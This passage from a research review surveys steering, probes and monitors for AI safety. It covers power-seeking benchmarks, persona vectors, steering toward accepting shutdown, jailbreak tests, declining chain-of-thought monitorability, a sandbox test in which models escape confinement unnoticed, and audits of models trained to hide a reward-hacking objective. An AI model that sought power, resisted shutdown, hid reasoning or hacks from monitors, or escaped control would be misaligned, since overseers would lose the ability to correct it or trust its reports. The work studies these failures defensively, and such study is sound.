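Here hₗ is the original model's activation, cₗ is the contrast vector, and vₗ is an optional fixed direction. The numbers α and β set the strength and sign of the edit. If h′ₗ is the corrected model's activation, training minimises the loss

L = Σₗ ‖m(h′ₗ − tₗ)‖₂

where the mask m is 1 for the tokens of the reply and 0 for the tokens before it.

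For example, the original activation might be (1.8, 0.4), with an activation of (2.6, 0.5) under a power-seeking instruction and (1.2, 0.5) under a power-averse one. The contrast vector is then (1.4, 0). With α = −0.5 and β = 0, the target is (1.1, 0.4). If the corrected model produces (1.5, 0.4), the loss is 0.4, and training adjusts A and B to reduce it.

LoRRA's training texts are ordinary instructions and replies, and its loss doesn't reward or punish any action. If the model behaves differently afterwards, the change came from training on activations alone. But LoRRA trains the model directly on an internal reading, which Amodei warns against. Once the activations have moved to the power-averse side, a probe along the same direction could give low scores whether or not the model had stopped seeking power.

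### Power-seeking in text adventures

Zou and colleagues tested LoRRA on MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark of text adventure games in which an agent reads a scene and picks an action from a list. The benchmark's power score adds up physical energy, money, influence over other characters' well-being, and social influence. *Aligning Machiavellian Agents* (Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports the score relative to an agent that picks actions at random, which scores 100, and Zou and colleagues appear to use the same scale. They trained two Llama-2 chat models to suppress or amplify power-seeking and immorality, and averaged the results over 30 test games.

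| Model and edit | Reward | Power | Immorality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, amplified | 16.8 | 108.0 | 110.0 |
| 7B, unedited | 19.5 | 106.2 | 100.2 |
| 7B, suppressed | 19.4 | 100.0 | 93.5 |
| 13B, amplified | 17.6 | 105.5 | 97.6 |
| 13B, unedited | 17.7 | 105.4 | 96.6 |
| 13B, suppressed | 18.8 | 99.9 | 92.4 |

Suppression lowered the power score by 6.2 points in the 7B model and 5.5 in the 13B model, with almost no loss of reward. These changes are small, but the unedited models scored only 5 or 6 points more than a random agent, so there was little power-seeking to remove. By comparison, an agent that Mujtaba and colleagues trained only to maximise reward had a power score of 163.67 on ten of the games.

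A model that had started choosing at random would also score about 100 for power, but the suppressed 7B model's reward makes this unlikely. The model earned 19.4 points, well above the roughly 12 earned by Mujtaba and colleagues' random agent, although the two studies used different sets of games.

An agent that gains a lot from power might lose more reward when it is steered away from seeking power. Mujtaba and colleagues used classifiers that read the text of each option to make harmful actions less likely. On average, this cut the reward-trained agent's power score from 163.67 to 96.4, but its points also fell from 29.67 to 15.6.

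Amplification had a much smaller effect than suppression, adding 1.8 points in the 7B model and 0.1 in the 13B model. Reward fell in the 7B model, so the edit may have made the agent play worse, and a worse player gains less power. This doesn't explain the 13B result, where reward barely changed. Neither model had reached the top of the scale, so a ceiling doesn't explain the small increases. The models' safety training might counteract a push towards power-seeking, but the experiment didn't test this. The published averages have no margins of error, so the 0.1 increase could easily be noise.

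These models date from 2023 and only had to choose from a list. Agents now plan and carry out long tasks with real tools, so the experiment is weak evidence about how the edit would affect them. The score also doesn't account for permission, since money raises it whether earned or stolen. A lower score therefore doesn't show that a model has become better at staying within its limits.

### Persona vectors and fine-tuning

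Fine-tuning can also move a model along a concept direction by accident. In emergent misalignment, a model fine-tuned on a narrow set of bad examples, such as code with hidden vulnerabilities, begins to give harmful answers to unrelated questions. In 2025, Chen and colleagues studied these changes using persona vectors, concept directions for traits such as evil, sycophancy and a tendency to hallucinate.

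To extract a persona vector, a researcher has the model answer a set of questions under an instruction to show the trait, and again under an instruction to behave well. A judge model discards answers that don't follow the instruction. The researcher then averages the model's activations for each set, using the tokens of its replies rather than scenarios it reads, and subtracts the second average from the first to get the vector.

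According to *Where is the Mind?* (2026), Chen and colleagues showed that these vectors predict and control the personality changes that narrow fine-tuning produces. If fine-tuning moves the average activation along the vector for evil from 1 to 3, for example, a developer should expect more harmful answers. The paper suggests this may be because fine-tuning can act like adding a fixed vector b to the activations at a layer. If b = αv for some persona vector v, fine-tuning and steering are the same operation. The direction can exist long before fine-tuning. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026), vectors from very early in pretraining, when a model learns only to predict text, could still steer the finished chat model.

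A developer could subtract the vector whenever the model runs. Chen and colleagues also proposed adding it during training. Suppose the training data would pull the average activation from 1 to 3. If the developer adds 2 throughout training, the average is already at 3, so the weights don't need to change to get it there. When training ends, the developer stops adding the vector and the average goes back to 1.

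In *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025) tested this independently on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba. They fine-tuned it on four sets of bad examples and measured the percentage of misaligned answers, both to general questions and to questions in the same domain as the training data.

| Training data | General, no defence | General, steered in training | Same domain, no defence | Same domain, steered in training |
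|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 4.0 | 0.1 | 51.6 | 51.3 |
| Legal | 25.3 | 1.0 | 22.7 | 3.9 |
| Medical | 19.8 | 0.2 | 51.7 | 29.7 |
| Security | 26.3 | 1.8 | 16.8 | 6.2 |

Steering cut misaligned answers to general questions by an average of 96.6 per cent. Except with code, it also stopped the model from learning much of what was in the training data, which is welcome when the data are bad but would be a drawback when they are useful. Steering did not block learning in two tests with harmless data, one on arithmetic with redefined symbols and one on questions in Faroese.

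The method worked badly in reinforcement learning, where a model learns from rewards for its own attempts. Ordinary reinforcement learning raised the score of a smaller model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, from 66 to 91 per cent on maths problems. With the evil vector added at a fifth of the strength in the table, the score stayed at 66 per cent, and at full strength it fell to 38. The vector may spoil the attempts that the model has to learn from. These results limit the method's use against power-seeking, since developers rely on reinforcement learning to train agents.

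Persona vectors may also have less effect on the traits of agents than on those of chatbots. Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026), in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, extracted vectors for 53 traits in Qwen3-8B and in gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI. Nine of the traits, such as resourcefulness, opportunism and autonomy, concerned work as an agent. At the highest strength, steering raised scores for these nine by an average of 3.8 points out of 100 in one model and 2.4 in the other, compared with 21.4 and 11.3 for general traits such as sarcasm. Both models already scored at least 70 on every agent trait without steering, which left less room for an increase. The researchers steered only towards the traits. For safety, it would be more useful to know whether subtracting the opportunism vector makes an agent less opportunistic.

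Weakening a bad trait also doesn't guarantee the good behaviour a developer wants instead. In *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* (2026), a model pushed back in 16 per cent of the cases where it should have. Steering it away from sycophancy raised that rate to only 20 per cent, while using a direction built from examples of constructive pushback raised it to 39 per cent. Similarly, an agent steered away from power-seeking might abandon the backup without asking anyone for access. A direction built from examples of agents asking for permission might work better.

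### Restoring an earlier model's activations

In *Representational Inertia*, Sharma and Trivedi (2026) copied whole activations from one version of a model into another instead of adding a direction. They ran an original model and its fine-tuned version on the same text. At one layer, they replaced the fine-tuned model's activations with the original's at every token, then ran the remaining fine-tuned layers as usual. This activation stitching is equivalent to joining the original's early layers to the fine-tuned model's late ones.

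One experiment used six pairs of models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. Each pair had a base model, trained only to predict text, and a version trained to follow instructions. The researchers gave the models 100 questions about scenarios with an opportunity to seek power. As they moved the stitch to later layers, most of the instruction-trained models began giving power-seeking answers at least 60 to 80 per cent of the time. Qwen2.5-14B was the exception and still avoided power in about 70 per cent of its answers.

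The result is more informative about training than about the models' desires. The late layers had also gone through training, yet they did not restore the trained answers. This does not show that the trained models had a hidden desire for power, because a base model continues text in many different voices, and the later the stitch, the more of the combined model is the base model.

Control experiments tested what the stitch's effect on refusals depends on. With base activations at layer 10, Llama-2-7B refused 28 per cent of harmful requests. With random noise of the same size as the difference between the two models' activations, it refused 98 per cent. With the average difference added as a fixed steering vector, it refused 94 per cent. This last result is hard to reconcile with the idea that fine-tuning amounts to adding a fixed vector, at least for this model's safety training, though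 the idea may hold better for narrow fine-tuning.

Stitching can also repair a model. After fine-tuning on bad medical advice, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model gave misaligned answers to 35.6 per cent of general questions. Substituting the original model's activations at layer 20 reduced the rate to 5.0 per cent. The quality of its medical advice rose to 58.3 out of 100, compared with 81.9 for the original model, so some of the fine-tuning survived. Such a layer would be useful to a developer who wanted to keep useful fine-tuning and remove its side effects, but there were few of them, because the bad medical advice and the general misalignment mostly disappeared at about the same depth.

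### Steering a model to accept shutdown

Resisting shutdown is a form of power-seeking. In *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B*, Davaripour (2026) tried to steer a very small model towards accepting shutdown. In each scenario, the model chose between STOP, which accepts the shutdown, and KEEP, which leaves the process running.

Davaripour didn't use contrasting prompts to find the direction. A model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit, before it turns the scores into probabilities. For each of 24 training scenarios, he computed the gradient g of the KEEP logit minus the STOP logit, which is the direction in activation space along which this difference grows fastest. The average of these gradients, scaled to length 1, is the steering direction v. The edit replaces the activation h with

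h + a‖h‖v

where ‖h‖ is the length of h, and a negative a should push the model towards STOP.

A classifier first checks whether the prompt is about shutdown. If it is, and KEEP is more probable than STOP, the procedure tries five steering strengths, from 1 to 20 per cent of the activation's length. It uses the weakest one that changes the answer to STOP without moving much probability to other words. If none works, it leaves the model unsteered.

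The final test had 192 scenarios, each with the two options in both orders. In 84 cases the classifier correctly detected shutdown and the model preferred KEEP. Steering changed two of these to STOP. In both, the model had already chosen STOP when the options appeared in the other order, so steering settled an inconsistent answer rather than overcoming a firm preference. Steering changed no decisions in the 96 scenarios unrelated to shutdown, even though the classifier wrongly flagged 8 of them.

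The procedure did so little harm partly because its safeguards rejected every change on a shutdown question except changes from KEEP to STOP. Trying several strengths also gives it several chances to find a change that works by luck. Davaripour notes that a fair comparison would need a baseline with the same number of attempts.

The low success rate may be due to using one direction for every scenario. For a small edit, the difference between the KEEP and STOP logits changes by about

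a‖h‖(g·v)

where g is now the gradient for that particular prompt. If g is at right angles to v, steering has almost no effect. If g·v is negative, an edit meant to favour STOP favours KEEP.

### Prompts where steering backfires

Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, measured how often steering moves a model the wrong way. They used the difference of means to steer the 7B Llama-2 chat model on 36 sets of multiple-choice questions about its behaviour and personality. For each question, they compared

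logit(answer showing the behaviour) − logit(other answer)

with and without steering. The average effect was positive, but on about a third of the questions the difference fell. Across the 36 sets, this share ranged from 3 to 50 per cent. A fall doesn't always change the model's answer, but it makes the intended answer less likely. *Analyzing the Generalization and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024) had earlier found several datasets where steering had the opposite effect on almost half the inputs.

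An average can hide this kind of disagreement. Suppose that in four of five training pairs, the example with the behaviour is 2 higher along some axis, and in the fifth pair it is 2 lower. The mean difference is 1.2, so steering adds 1.2 to every prompt. Prompts like those in the fifth pair then move away from the behaviour. Braun and colleagues found that steering worked better when the differences within training pairs pointed in similar directions, and when the activations with and without the behaviour overlapped less along the steering direction.

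A developer can check both properties before steering, and *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026), a master's thesis that extends this work, recommends them as a practical diagnostic. Steering can also become less effective when the prompts change in reasonable ways, as *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) notes, so passing the check on one dataset isn't enough.

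An edit meant to reduce power-seeking could lower the overall rate of incidents and still be dangerous. Suppose an agent takes unauthorised access in 50 of 1,000 jobs, and steering cuts this to 20. If the unedited agent behaved properly in ten of those 20 jobs, the edit prevented 40 incidents but caused ten new ones. The developer would be worse off if the new incidents involved administrator rights and the prevented ones involved only a log file. The developer therefore has to compare the two versions of the agent job by job.

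### Side effects on other behaviour

Even when steering changes the target behaviour as intended, it can damage the model's other abilities. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared 23 methods on two of Google's open Gemma models and found that stronger effects generally came with larger side effects. No steering method had a stronger effect than a well-written prompt without also doing more damage.

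Their results for the difference of means on the smaller model show how poor the trade can be. The judge scored replies from 0 to 2 on each measure:

| Prompts | Gain in the target concept | Loss of relevance to the instruction | Loss of fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.26 |
| Four other languages | 0.31 | 0.61 | 0.58 |

The target effect carried over to the other languages, but the damage more than doubled. A developer who tested only the target concept would have missed this. Methods that learn their direction by training on the desired outputs usually did better. The best of these methods on the same model gained 1.31 in English and lost 0.48 in relevance and 0.07 in fluency.

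Steering one behaviour can also change others. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) steered three open models along directions for around 50 behaviours and measured the effect of each on a list of 67. Between 33 and 50 per cent of the pairs of steered and measured behaviours showed a significant effect. Steering towards initiative in Gemma-3-4B changed 36 other behaviours. A developer might reduce something close to initiative in an agent that oversteps its permissions, and this edit could have many unintended effects. Much of the pattern came from a single trade-off between elaborate and terse replies, but about half of the significant effects remained after the researchers removed it.

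The angle between two directions predicts these effects poorly, explaining at most 23 per cent of the variation. The angle is the same whichever direction is used for steering, but the effects often differ. In Gemma-3-4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, while steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Ong and colleagues made better predictions by estimating how a steering direction would travel through the later layers, then reading the result with probes. For the large effects they flagged, this method correctly predicted an increase or a decrease 68 to 78 per cent of the time. That is accurate enough to help developers decide what to test, but they still need to run the tests.

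Editing a representation can also change safety behaviours. A direction nearly at right angles to the refusal direction could still affect refusals, and Zou and colleagues found that raising a model's happiness could make it more willing to comply with harmful requests. *SteeringSafety* (2025) found that side effects were largest for social behaviour and moral judgement, while reasoning hardly changed. A standard reasoning test could therefore miss the side effects that matter most for safety.

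### What a successful edit proves

If adding a direction makes a model seek power, the direction can cause power-seeking, but it isn't necessarily the usual cause. Similarly, caffeine can keep people awake, but most people who are awake at noon would be awake without it.

According to *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (2026), a direction that reliably controls a behaviour should pass versions of Zou and colleagues' manipulation and termination tests. Adding the direction should produce or strengthen the behaviour, and ablating it should suppress the behaviour. Passing both tests is better evidence than passing one, provided the model still works after the ablation.

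Different directions can also have much the same effect. Braun and colleagues made steering vectors from the same examples using seven types of prompt. The vectors steered about equally well, but some pairs were almost at right angles, with a cosine as low as 0.07, so they can't all be the model's single representation of the behaviour. Bajwa and Poesio found that steering can change how a model judges a text without changing its behaviour to match, or the reverse. An edit that makes a model describe a plan as a power grab may not make it any less likely to follow the plan.

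A successful edit at one layer doesn't show where the behaviour comes from either. When a stitch at layer 10 removes a trained behaviour, training may have put the behaviour in the first ten layers, or the later layers may be unable to override the base model's activations. Sharma and Trivedi tested this by also stitching in the opposite direction, from the fine-tuned model into the base model. Installing some behaviours took many more layers than removing them, so the layer where a behaviour disappeared didn't reliably show where the model produced it.

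To learn why an agent uses a colleague's password, a researcher has to start with unedited runs. If the score for power-seeking rises just before the agent uses the password, and lowering it to its usual level makes the agent ask for access instead, the direction probably plays a part in the normal behaviour. If the score never rises, steering may still stop the agent, perhaps by making it more cautious in general.

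## Comparison with text monitors, prompting and retraining

Without access to activations, a developer can still stop an agent from using a colleague's password by writing a rule into its instructions, retraining it on examples of good behaviour, or having another model read its commands before they run. Most safeguards already work in one of these ways, so developers have to weigh probes and steering against them.

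Most studies compare steering methods with each other and probes with each other, not with text monitors, prompting or retraining. *When Do Model Internals Help?* (Guan, Chen and Pan, 2026) compares internal methods with the usual alternatives under matched conditions.

### Steering against preference training

The researchers tried to make three open models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, refuse harmful requests. They trained every method on the same 5,406 examples, each with one safe and one unsafe reply.

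The conventional method was direct preference optimization (DPO), which changes a model's weights to make preferred replies more likely. Let π be the probability that the model in training gives to a reply, and π₀ the probability that the original model gave it. For a safe reply y⁺ and an unsafe reply y⁻, DPO minimises

−log σ(β[log(π(y⁺)/π₀(y⁺)) − log(π(y⁻)/π₀(y⁻))])

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)) and β is 0.1 in this study. Before training, both ratios are 1 and the loss is 0.693. If training doubles the probability of the safe reply and halves that of the unsafe one, the loss falls to 0.626.

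Guan and colleagues compared DPO with three kinds of steering. Contrastive activation addition uses the difference of means between safe and unsafe replies. Probe-based steering uses the weights of a linear probe. Both add the same direction for every prompt. Flow-based steering instead trains a small network u that takes an activation as input and outputs a direction in which to move it. The method moves each activation in three steps,

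x ← x + (0.7/3) u(x, t)

where t is the progress along the path. The push can therefore differ between prompts, which might avoid some of the failures of a fixed direction.

They tested the models with two jailbreaks, prompts written to make a model comply with requests it would normally refuse. One, called AIM, is an instruction to play an amoral character. The other, refusal suppression, is an instruction not to use the usual words of refusal. A judge model labelled each reply by whether it gave usable help, and its labels matched an author's on 98.6 per cent of 624 replies. The researchers then fine-tuned the models on 20,000 harmless examples and repeated the tests without renewing any safeguard.

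The table gives averages over the three models, in per cent, before and after this fine-tuning:

| Method | AIM succeeds | Refusal suppression succeeds | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.1 → 73.5 | 28.8 → 39.4 | 20.5 → 16.9 |
| DPO | 2.7 → 43.6 | 1.7 → 14.9 | 27.7 → 17.5 |
| Contrastive activation addition | 40.7 → 73.9 | 29.1 → 39.8 | 21.7 → 16.4 |
| Probe-based steering | 40.9 → 73.5 | 28.9 → 39.1 | 20.3 → 16.4 |
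| Flow-based steering | 30.8 → 60.2 | 19.8 → 35.8 | 28.1 → 30.8 |

DPO nearly eliminated both attacks, while the two fixed directions had almost no effect on them. Flow-based steering reduced the attacks somewhat, but it made the models refuse as many harmless requests as DPO did, and it lowered their score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, from 65.9 to 61.6 per cent.

The comparison may be a little unfair to the fixed directions. Guan and colleagues scaled them to length 1 and added them once, which could be a very small push if the activations are much longer. However, they also tried other layers and up to four times the strength. The best result for contrastive activation addition was a fall from 60.6 to 51.4 per cent in the smallest model. At one layer of Llama-3.1-8B, the strongest push had a clear effect, but the opposite of the intended one. It raised attack success from 38.8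 to 61.8 per cent and cut refusals of harmless requests from 11.5 to 2.0 per cent. The difference between safe and unsafe replies may include much besides refusal.

Average attack success against the DPO models rose from 2.7 to 43.6 per cent after harmless fine-tuning, but the models without a safeguard also got much worse. DPO's advantage over them on AIM fell from 38.4 to 29.9 percentage points, so it kept more than three-quarters of its benefit. Results also varied widely between the fine-tuned DPO models. AIM succeeded only 2.9 per cent of the time against Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 86.9 per cent against the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. The effect of fine-tuning on flow-based steering was just as hard to predict. On Llama, attack success fell after fine-tuning with steering at layer 16, but rose from 7.7 to 71.2 per cent with steering at layer 8, which had looked better before fine-tuning.

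In some tests on the smallest model, flow-based steering matched or beat DPO when both learned from a small set of carefully chosen pairs. This could matter for power-seeking, where good examples are scarce. DPO kept improving with more pairs, while the fixed directions hardly did.

### Asking in words

Prompting is the easiest way to change a model's behaviour. *AxBench* (2025) compares it with fine-tuning and steering on a large set of concepts, using two of Google's Gemma 2 models. In the steering test, a method has to make the model include a given concept in its replies while still following the user's instruction. Prompting did best, followed by fine-tuning, and sparse autoencoders were not competitive. But when the task was to detect a concept instead of producing it, methods that read activations did best, including the simple difference of means.

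A reply, *Steering LLMs?* (2026), argues that sparse autoencoders can outperform simple baselines, so their ranking is still disputed. The result for prompting has held up better, since Yang and colleagues' later comparison of steering methods also favoured a well-written prompt.

Both comparisons measure whether a model can show a concept when someone wants it to. Developers usually want an agent to refrain from something, which may conflict with a goal it already has. Clear instructions help with this too. In Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues' experiments, models took more shortcuts when the policy was vague. It makes sense to tell an agent plainly which accounts it may use before steering it away from power-seeking.

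A prompt works only if the model acts on it, though. The opportunistic administrator would obey a rule about passwords only when it expected a check. A developer also can't easily use a prompt to make a model stop suspecting a test, since a tester might also write "this is not a test". Subtracting a direction for evaluation awareness, as Anthropic did with Claude Sonnet 4.5, doesn't depend on the model believing what it reads, so prompting is a poor substitute in this narrow use.

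### Probes against text monitors

Guan and colleagues also compared monitors on replies written by Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. Four linear probes read that model's activations at one layer and combined the token scores in different ways. The two text monitors were a 7-billion-parameter model that the researchers fine-tuned for the task and Qwen3Guard-Stream, a 4-billion-parameter safety classifier that they used unchanged.

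Each monitor scored finished replies, with a threshold chosen on separate data to give a 1 per cent false positive rate. It also scored replies as the model wrote them, with a different threshold, and raised an alarm the first time a score crossed it.

| Monitor | AUROC | Finished replies: caught (%) | Finished replies: false positives (%) | While writing: caught (%) | While writing: false positives (%) |
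|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean probe | 0.982 | 89.6 | 3.9 | 90.8 | 8.1 |
| Last-token probe | 0.972 | 73.7 | 2.5 | 61.8 | 14.5 |
| Rolling-window probe | 0.971 | 92.8 | 6.8 | 91.3 | 1.7 |
| Attention probe | 0.965 | 85.5 | 3.9 | 82.4 | 4.7 |
| Fine-tuned text monitor | 0.995 | 92.8 | 0.2 | 57.5 | 16.3 |
| Qwen3Guard-Stream | 0.996 | 95.1 | 2.1 | 94.8 | 5.8 |

The difference between the best probe's AUROC of 0.982 and the best text monitor's 0.996 is large in practice. If 1,000 of a million finished replies were harmful, the mean probe would catch 896 of them and raise about 39,000 false alarms, at the rates in the table. The fine-tuned text monitor would catch 928 and raise about 2,000. The probes also exceeded their target false-positive rate by more. With a target of 5 per cent, the mean probe's actual rate was 19.0 per cent, compared with 5.6 per cent for Qwen3Guard-Stream.

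The ranking changed when the monitors had to check replies as they were being written. The fine-tuned text monitor, which was excellent on finished replies, missed over 40 per cent of harmful ones and had the most false positives. The rolling-window probe had the fewest false positives. Qwen3Guard-Stream caught slightly more harmful replies than the probe and raised its first alarm sooner, typically 3 per cent of the way through a reply, compared with 14 per cent for the probe. The study didn't establish whether either alarm came before the harmful part.

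The probes' clearest advantage is that they add little computation, because they reuse activations that the model has to compute anyway. Qwen3Guard-Stream needed about 760,000 times as much additional computation as the rolling-window probe. If the probe filtered replies for the text monitor at the 1 per cent setting, it would pass on about 7 per cent of harmless replies and miss about 7 per cent of harmful ones. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes an internal monitoring system that uses activation probes first and then a model-based reviewer.

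Separate scores for each monitor don't show whether a probe would catch harmful replies that the text monitor misses. The task also favours text monitors, because whether a reply gives usable help with a crime depends on its content, which a text monitor can read in full. If a model has a hidden goal, its reply may be innocent and the evidence may be elsewhere. Guan and colleagues tested harmful requests to fairly small open models, and their attackers did not adapt to the safeguards. Their results are good evidence about filtering such requests, but little evidence about whether a probe could tell the compliant administrator from the opportunistic one.

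### Blocking what a monitor flags

The same study tested whether monitoring could repair a safeguard that fine-tuning had weakened. Across the two jailbreaks, attacks on the 14-billion-parameter DPO model succeeded 5.8 per cent of the time before the harmless fine-tuning and 50.0 per cent afterwards. Replacing every reply flagged by the rolling-window probe with a refusal cut the rate to 4.2 per cent, while refusals of harmless requests rose only from 10.8 to 12.4 per cent. Asking the model to write a safe version of each flagged reply worked equally well on this model, but less reliably on others.

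This result supports blocking more strongly than it supports looking inside the model. To save on training, Guan and colleagues passed the finished conversations through the separate 32-billion-parameter model and applied the probe to that model's activations, rather than to those of the model that wrote the replies. The probe therefore had no information beyond the text, so in this experiment it was an unusual text monitor, without a probe's usual compute savings. Ordinary text monitors also reduced successful attacks when the researchers used them to trigger blocking.

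### Reasoning that models don't write down

Text monitors have worked well on agents largely because many models write out their reasoning before they act. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, called this "a new and fragile opportunity" for safety. *Monitoring Monitorability* found that reading the chain of thought worked better than watching actions alone, and that longer reasoning was usually easier to monitor. In experiments in METR's *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026), agents tried to complete a secret side task without a monitor noticing. When monitors could read GPT-5's reasoning, the share of attempts they caught rose by more than 50 percentage points. The increase was much smaller for Claude Sonnet 4.5, perhaps because METR had only summaries of its reasoning, or because monitors already caught it very often without the summaries.

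There is now good evidence that this source of information is shrinking. The UK government's AI Security Institute tests models before their release. Its paper *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reports that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, "some faster than we anticipated".

The institute measured how hard a maths problem a model could solve without writing any working. According to a Chinese news report on the study, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, up from a previous best of about 6 minutes. Maths problems are only a stand-in for the planning that worries safety researchers. But deciding to use a password from a configuration file takes much less thought than a 40-minute problem, so a model with this ability would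 hardly need to write the decision down.

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) traces part of the trend to pretraining. The study relates unwritten reasoning to perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. For a text of n tokens,

perplexity = exp(−(log p₁ + … + log pₙ)/n)

where pⱼ is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A model that always gave the right token a probability of 1/4 would have a perplexity of 4, and better prediction lowers the number. OpenAI's researchers found that models with lower perplexity reason better without writing, and that some changes in architecture have the same effect.

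Pretraining minimises the logarithm of perplexity, so developers can't easily avoid making chains of thought harder to monitor while they keep improving their models. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) argues that the relationship between perplexity and monitorability is consistent enough to justify every leading developer publishing its own figures.

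A model might also write out its reasoning but omit the incriminating part. In March 2026, OpenAI reported that models were bad at controlling what their chains of thought contained, and that more training after pretraining made them worse at it. The November study found that reinforcement learning, a form of such training, and training on data generated by other models can increase this control. The two findings may concern different models and training methods, but the later one makes it risky to rely on models being bad at this.

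Developers can accidentally make the problem worse. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes Google's safety card for Gemini 4 Argon, which analyses a small experimental run where training put pressure on the chain of thought. The share of reward hacks that went unmentioned in the reasoning rose from 11.2 per cent at the start of the run to 36.4 per cent at the end. Words associated with hacking became 61 per cent less frequent, while signs of hacking in the solutions rose by 26 per cent. In a comparable run without that pressure, the model mentioned its hacks about as often at the end as at the start.

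If a model reasons without writing, the computation still has to happen in its activations, so internal monitors should become more valuable relative to text monitors. Goodfire's probes for reward hacking already caught cases that chain-of-thought monitors missed. But these studies measured the decline of text monitoring, and a probe won't necessarily detect what the text leaves out. Researchers also use written reasoning to label the examples they train probes on. When a model stops writing down why it took a password, it becomes harder both to read its motive directly and to build a probe for it.

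### Where the text is still enough

Text monitors still work well when misbehaviour takes a lot of planning. Recent models can leave a topic out of their reasoning when told to, but the institute found that they struggle to do so over tens of thousands of words. Taylor, writing in a personal capacity in May 2026, thought developers could usually catch AI systems that deliberately did bad things, for instance through the chain of thought.

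In a more recent sandbox experiment, the institute told models to escape from simulated environments meant to confine them, while a monitor checked their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest environment, 45 per cent of Claude Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded without an alarm, compared with under 15 per cent for earlier models. Although this version had its safeguards off, it refused to try in 64 per cent of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16 per cent of all runs. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complex actions.

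OpenAI's own findings are similarly mixed. *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes OpenAI's system card, which reports that Astra's chain of thought contains less incriminating information than that of earlier models. But 凤凰网 reports that when OpenAI's agents tried to tamper with records of their own activity, they said so openly in their written reasoning.

The most useful text for monitoring power-seeking may be the record of what an agent did. A command that logs in with a colleague's password includes the account name, whatever the agent was thinking. The record is less useful when the agent obtains access properly and means to misuse it later, because the request looks the same regardless of motive and a capable model no longer has to write out its reasoning.

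## Auditing a model for undesirable goals

An auditor tries to find an undesirable goal, such as an intention to misuse access later, before the model acts on it. The auditor has to judge the whole model, including what it would do in untested situations, whereas a monitor scores single actions or replies for a known concept.

Auditors usually begin with behaviour that looks odd, then examine the model's internals for clues to the cause. If they form a hypothesis, they test it by changing something and checking whether the behaviour changes as predicted. They then look for confirmation that doesn't depend on the tool they used to form the hypothesis.

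An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another foreign language. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues investigated using natural language autoencoders, which turn activations into text, and found references to Russian in that text long before the model wrote any Russian. In one transcript, these references came before the only obvious cue, the word "vodka". When the researchers replaced it with "champagne", the model still answered in Russian. They suspected that some training examples had prompts translated into English but replies left untranslated, and later found such examples in the training data.

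The internal readings suggested what to search for, and the training data provided the conclusive evidence. An audit for a hidden goal can be much harder, because there may be no odd behaviour to start from and no faulty file to find.

### A hidden objective and four teams

Researchers test auditing methods on model organisms, models they have deliberately given a flaw. In an auditing game, one group implants the flaw and other groups try to find it without knowing what it is. Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran such a game in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). Their model had learned to exploit errors in reward models, which score a model's answers during training.

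The researchers implanted the flaw in two stages. They first trained the model on text that included synthetic documents about an invented Oxford research paper, which listed 52 preferences that all reward models supposedly share, such as liking recipes with chocolate and disliking advice to see a doctor. They then used fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to teach the model to act on 47 of these preferences and to hide that it was doing so. To win, an auditing team had to find the objective that connected the resulting behaviors, so noticing a single preference, such as the one for chocolate, was not enough.

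Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) recount in *AuditBench* that three of the four teams succeeded. Those three had the model's weights and training data, and between them they used sparse autoencoders, prompts designed to provoke revealing behaviour, and searches of the data. The fourth team could only converse with the model.

The result doesn't show how much reading activations helped, because the successful teams could also find the documents that described the flaw. Later experiments used AI agents as auditors. According to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, these agents succeeded with a sparse autoencoder trained on the same data as the flawed model, but failed with one whose training data left out the synthetic documents. The successful autoencoder may have helped partly by letting the agents search for text that revealed the flaw.

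### Internal tools against conversation

One flaw and four teams are too few to compare auditing tools, and a team can't repeat the audit once it knows the flaw. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore built 56 flawed models and had an AI agent audit each one many times.

Each model has one of 14 hidden behaviours. One model gives only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers, for example, and another subtly favours Russia's geopolitical interests. For each behaviour, the researchers trained some models on conversations that demonstrate it and others on documents that describe it. They also used two methods to train the models not to confess. The milder method showed the models only replies that kept the secret, and the harsher one also penalised confessions.

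The auditor was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model. It could always chat with its target, and in most experiments it had one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it made ten guesses, and the audit counted as a success if any of them was right.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Uses activations | Successful audits (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | 35.5 |
| Continuing raw text, many varied inputs | No | 58.0 |
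| Writing the user's next message, many varied inputs | No | 53.2 |
| Supplying the start of the model's reply, many varied inputs | No | 51.6 |
| Steering towards honesty | Yes | 22.3 |

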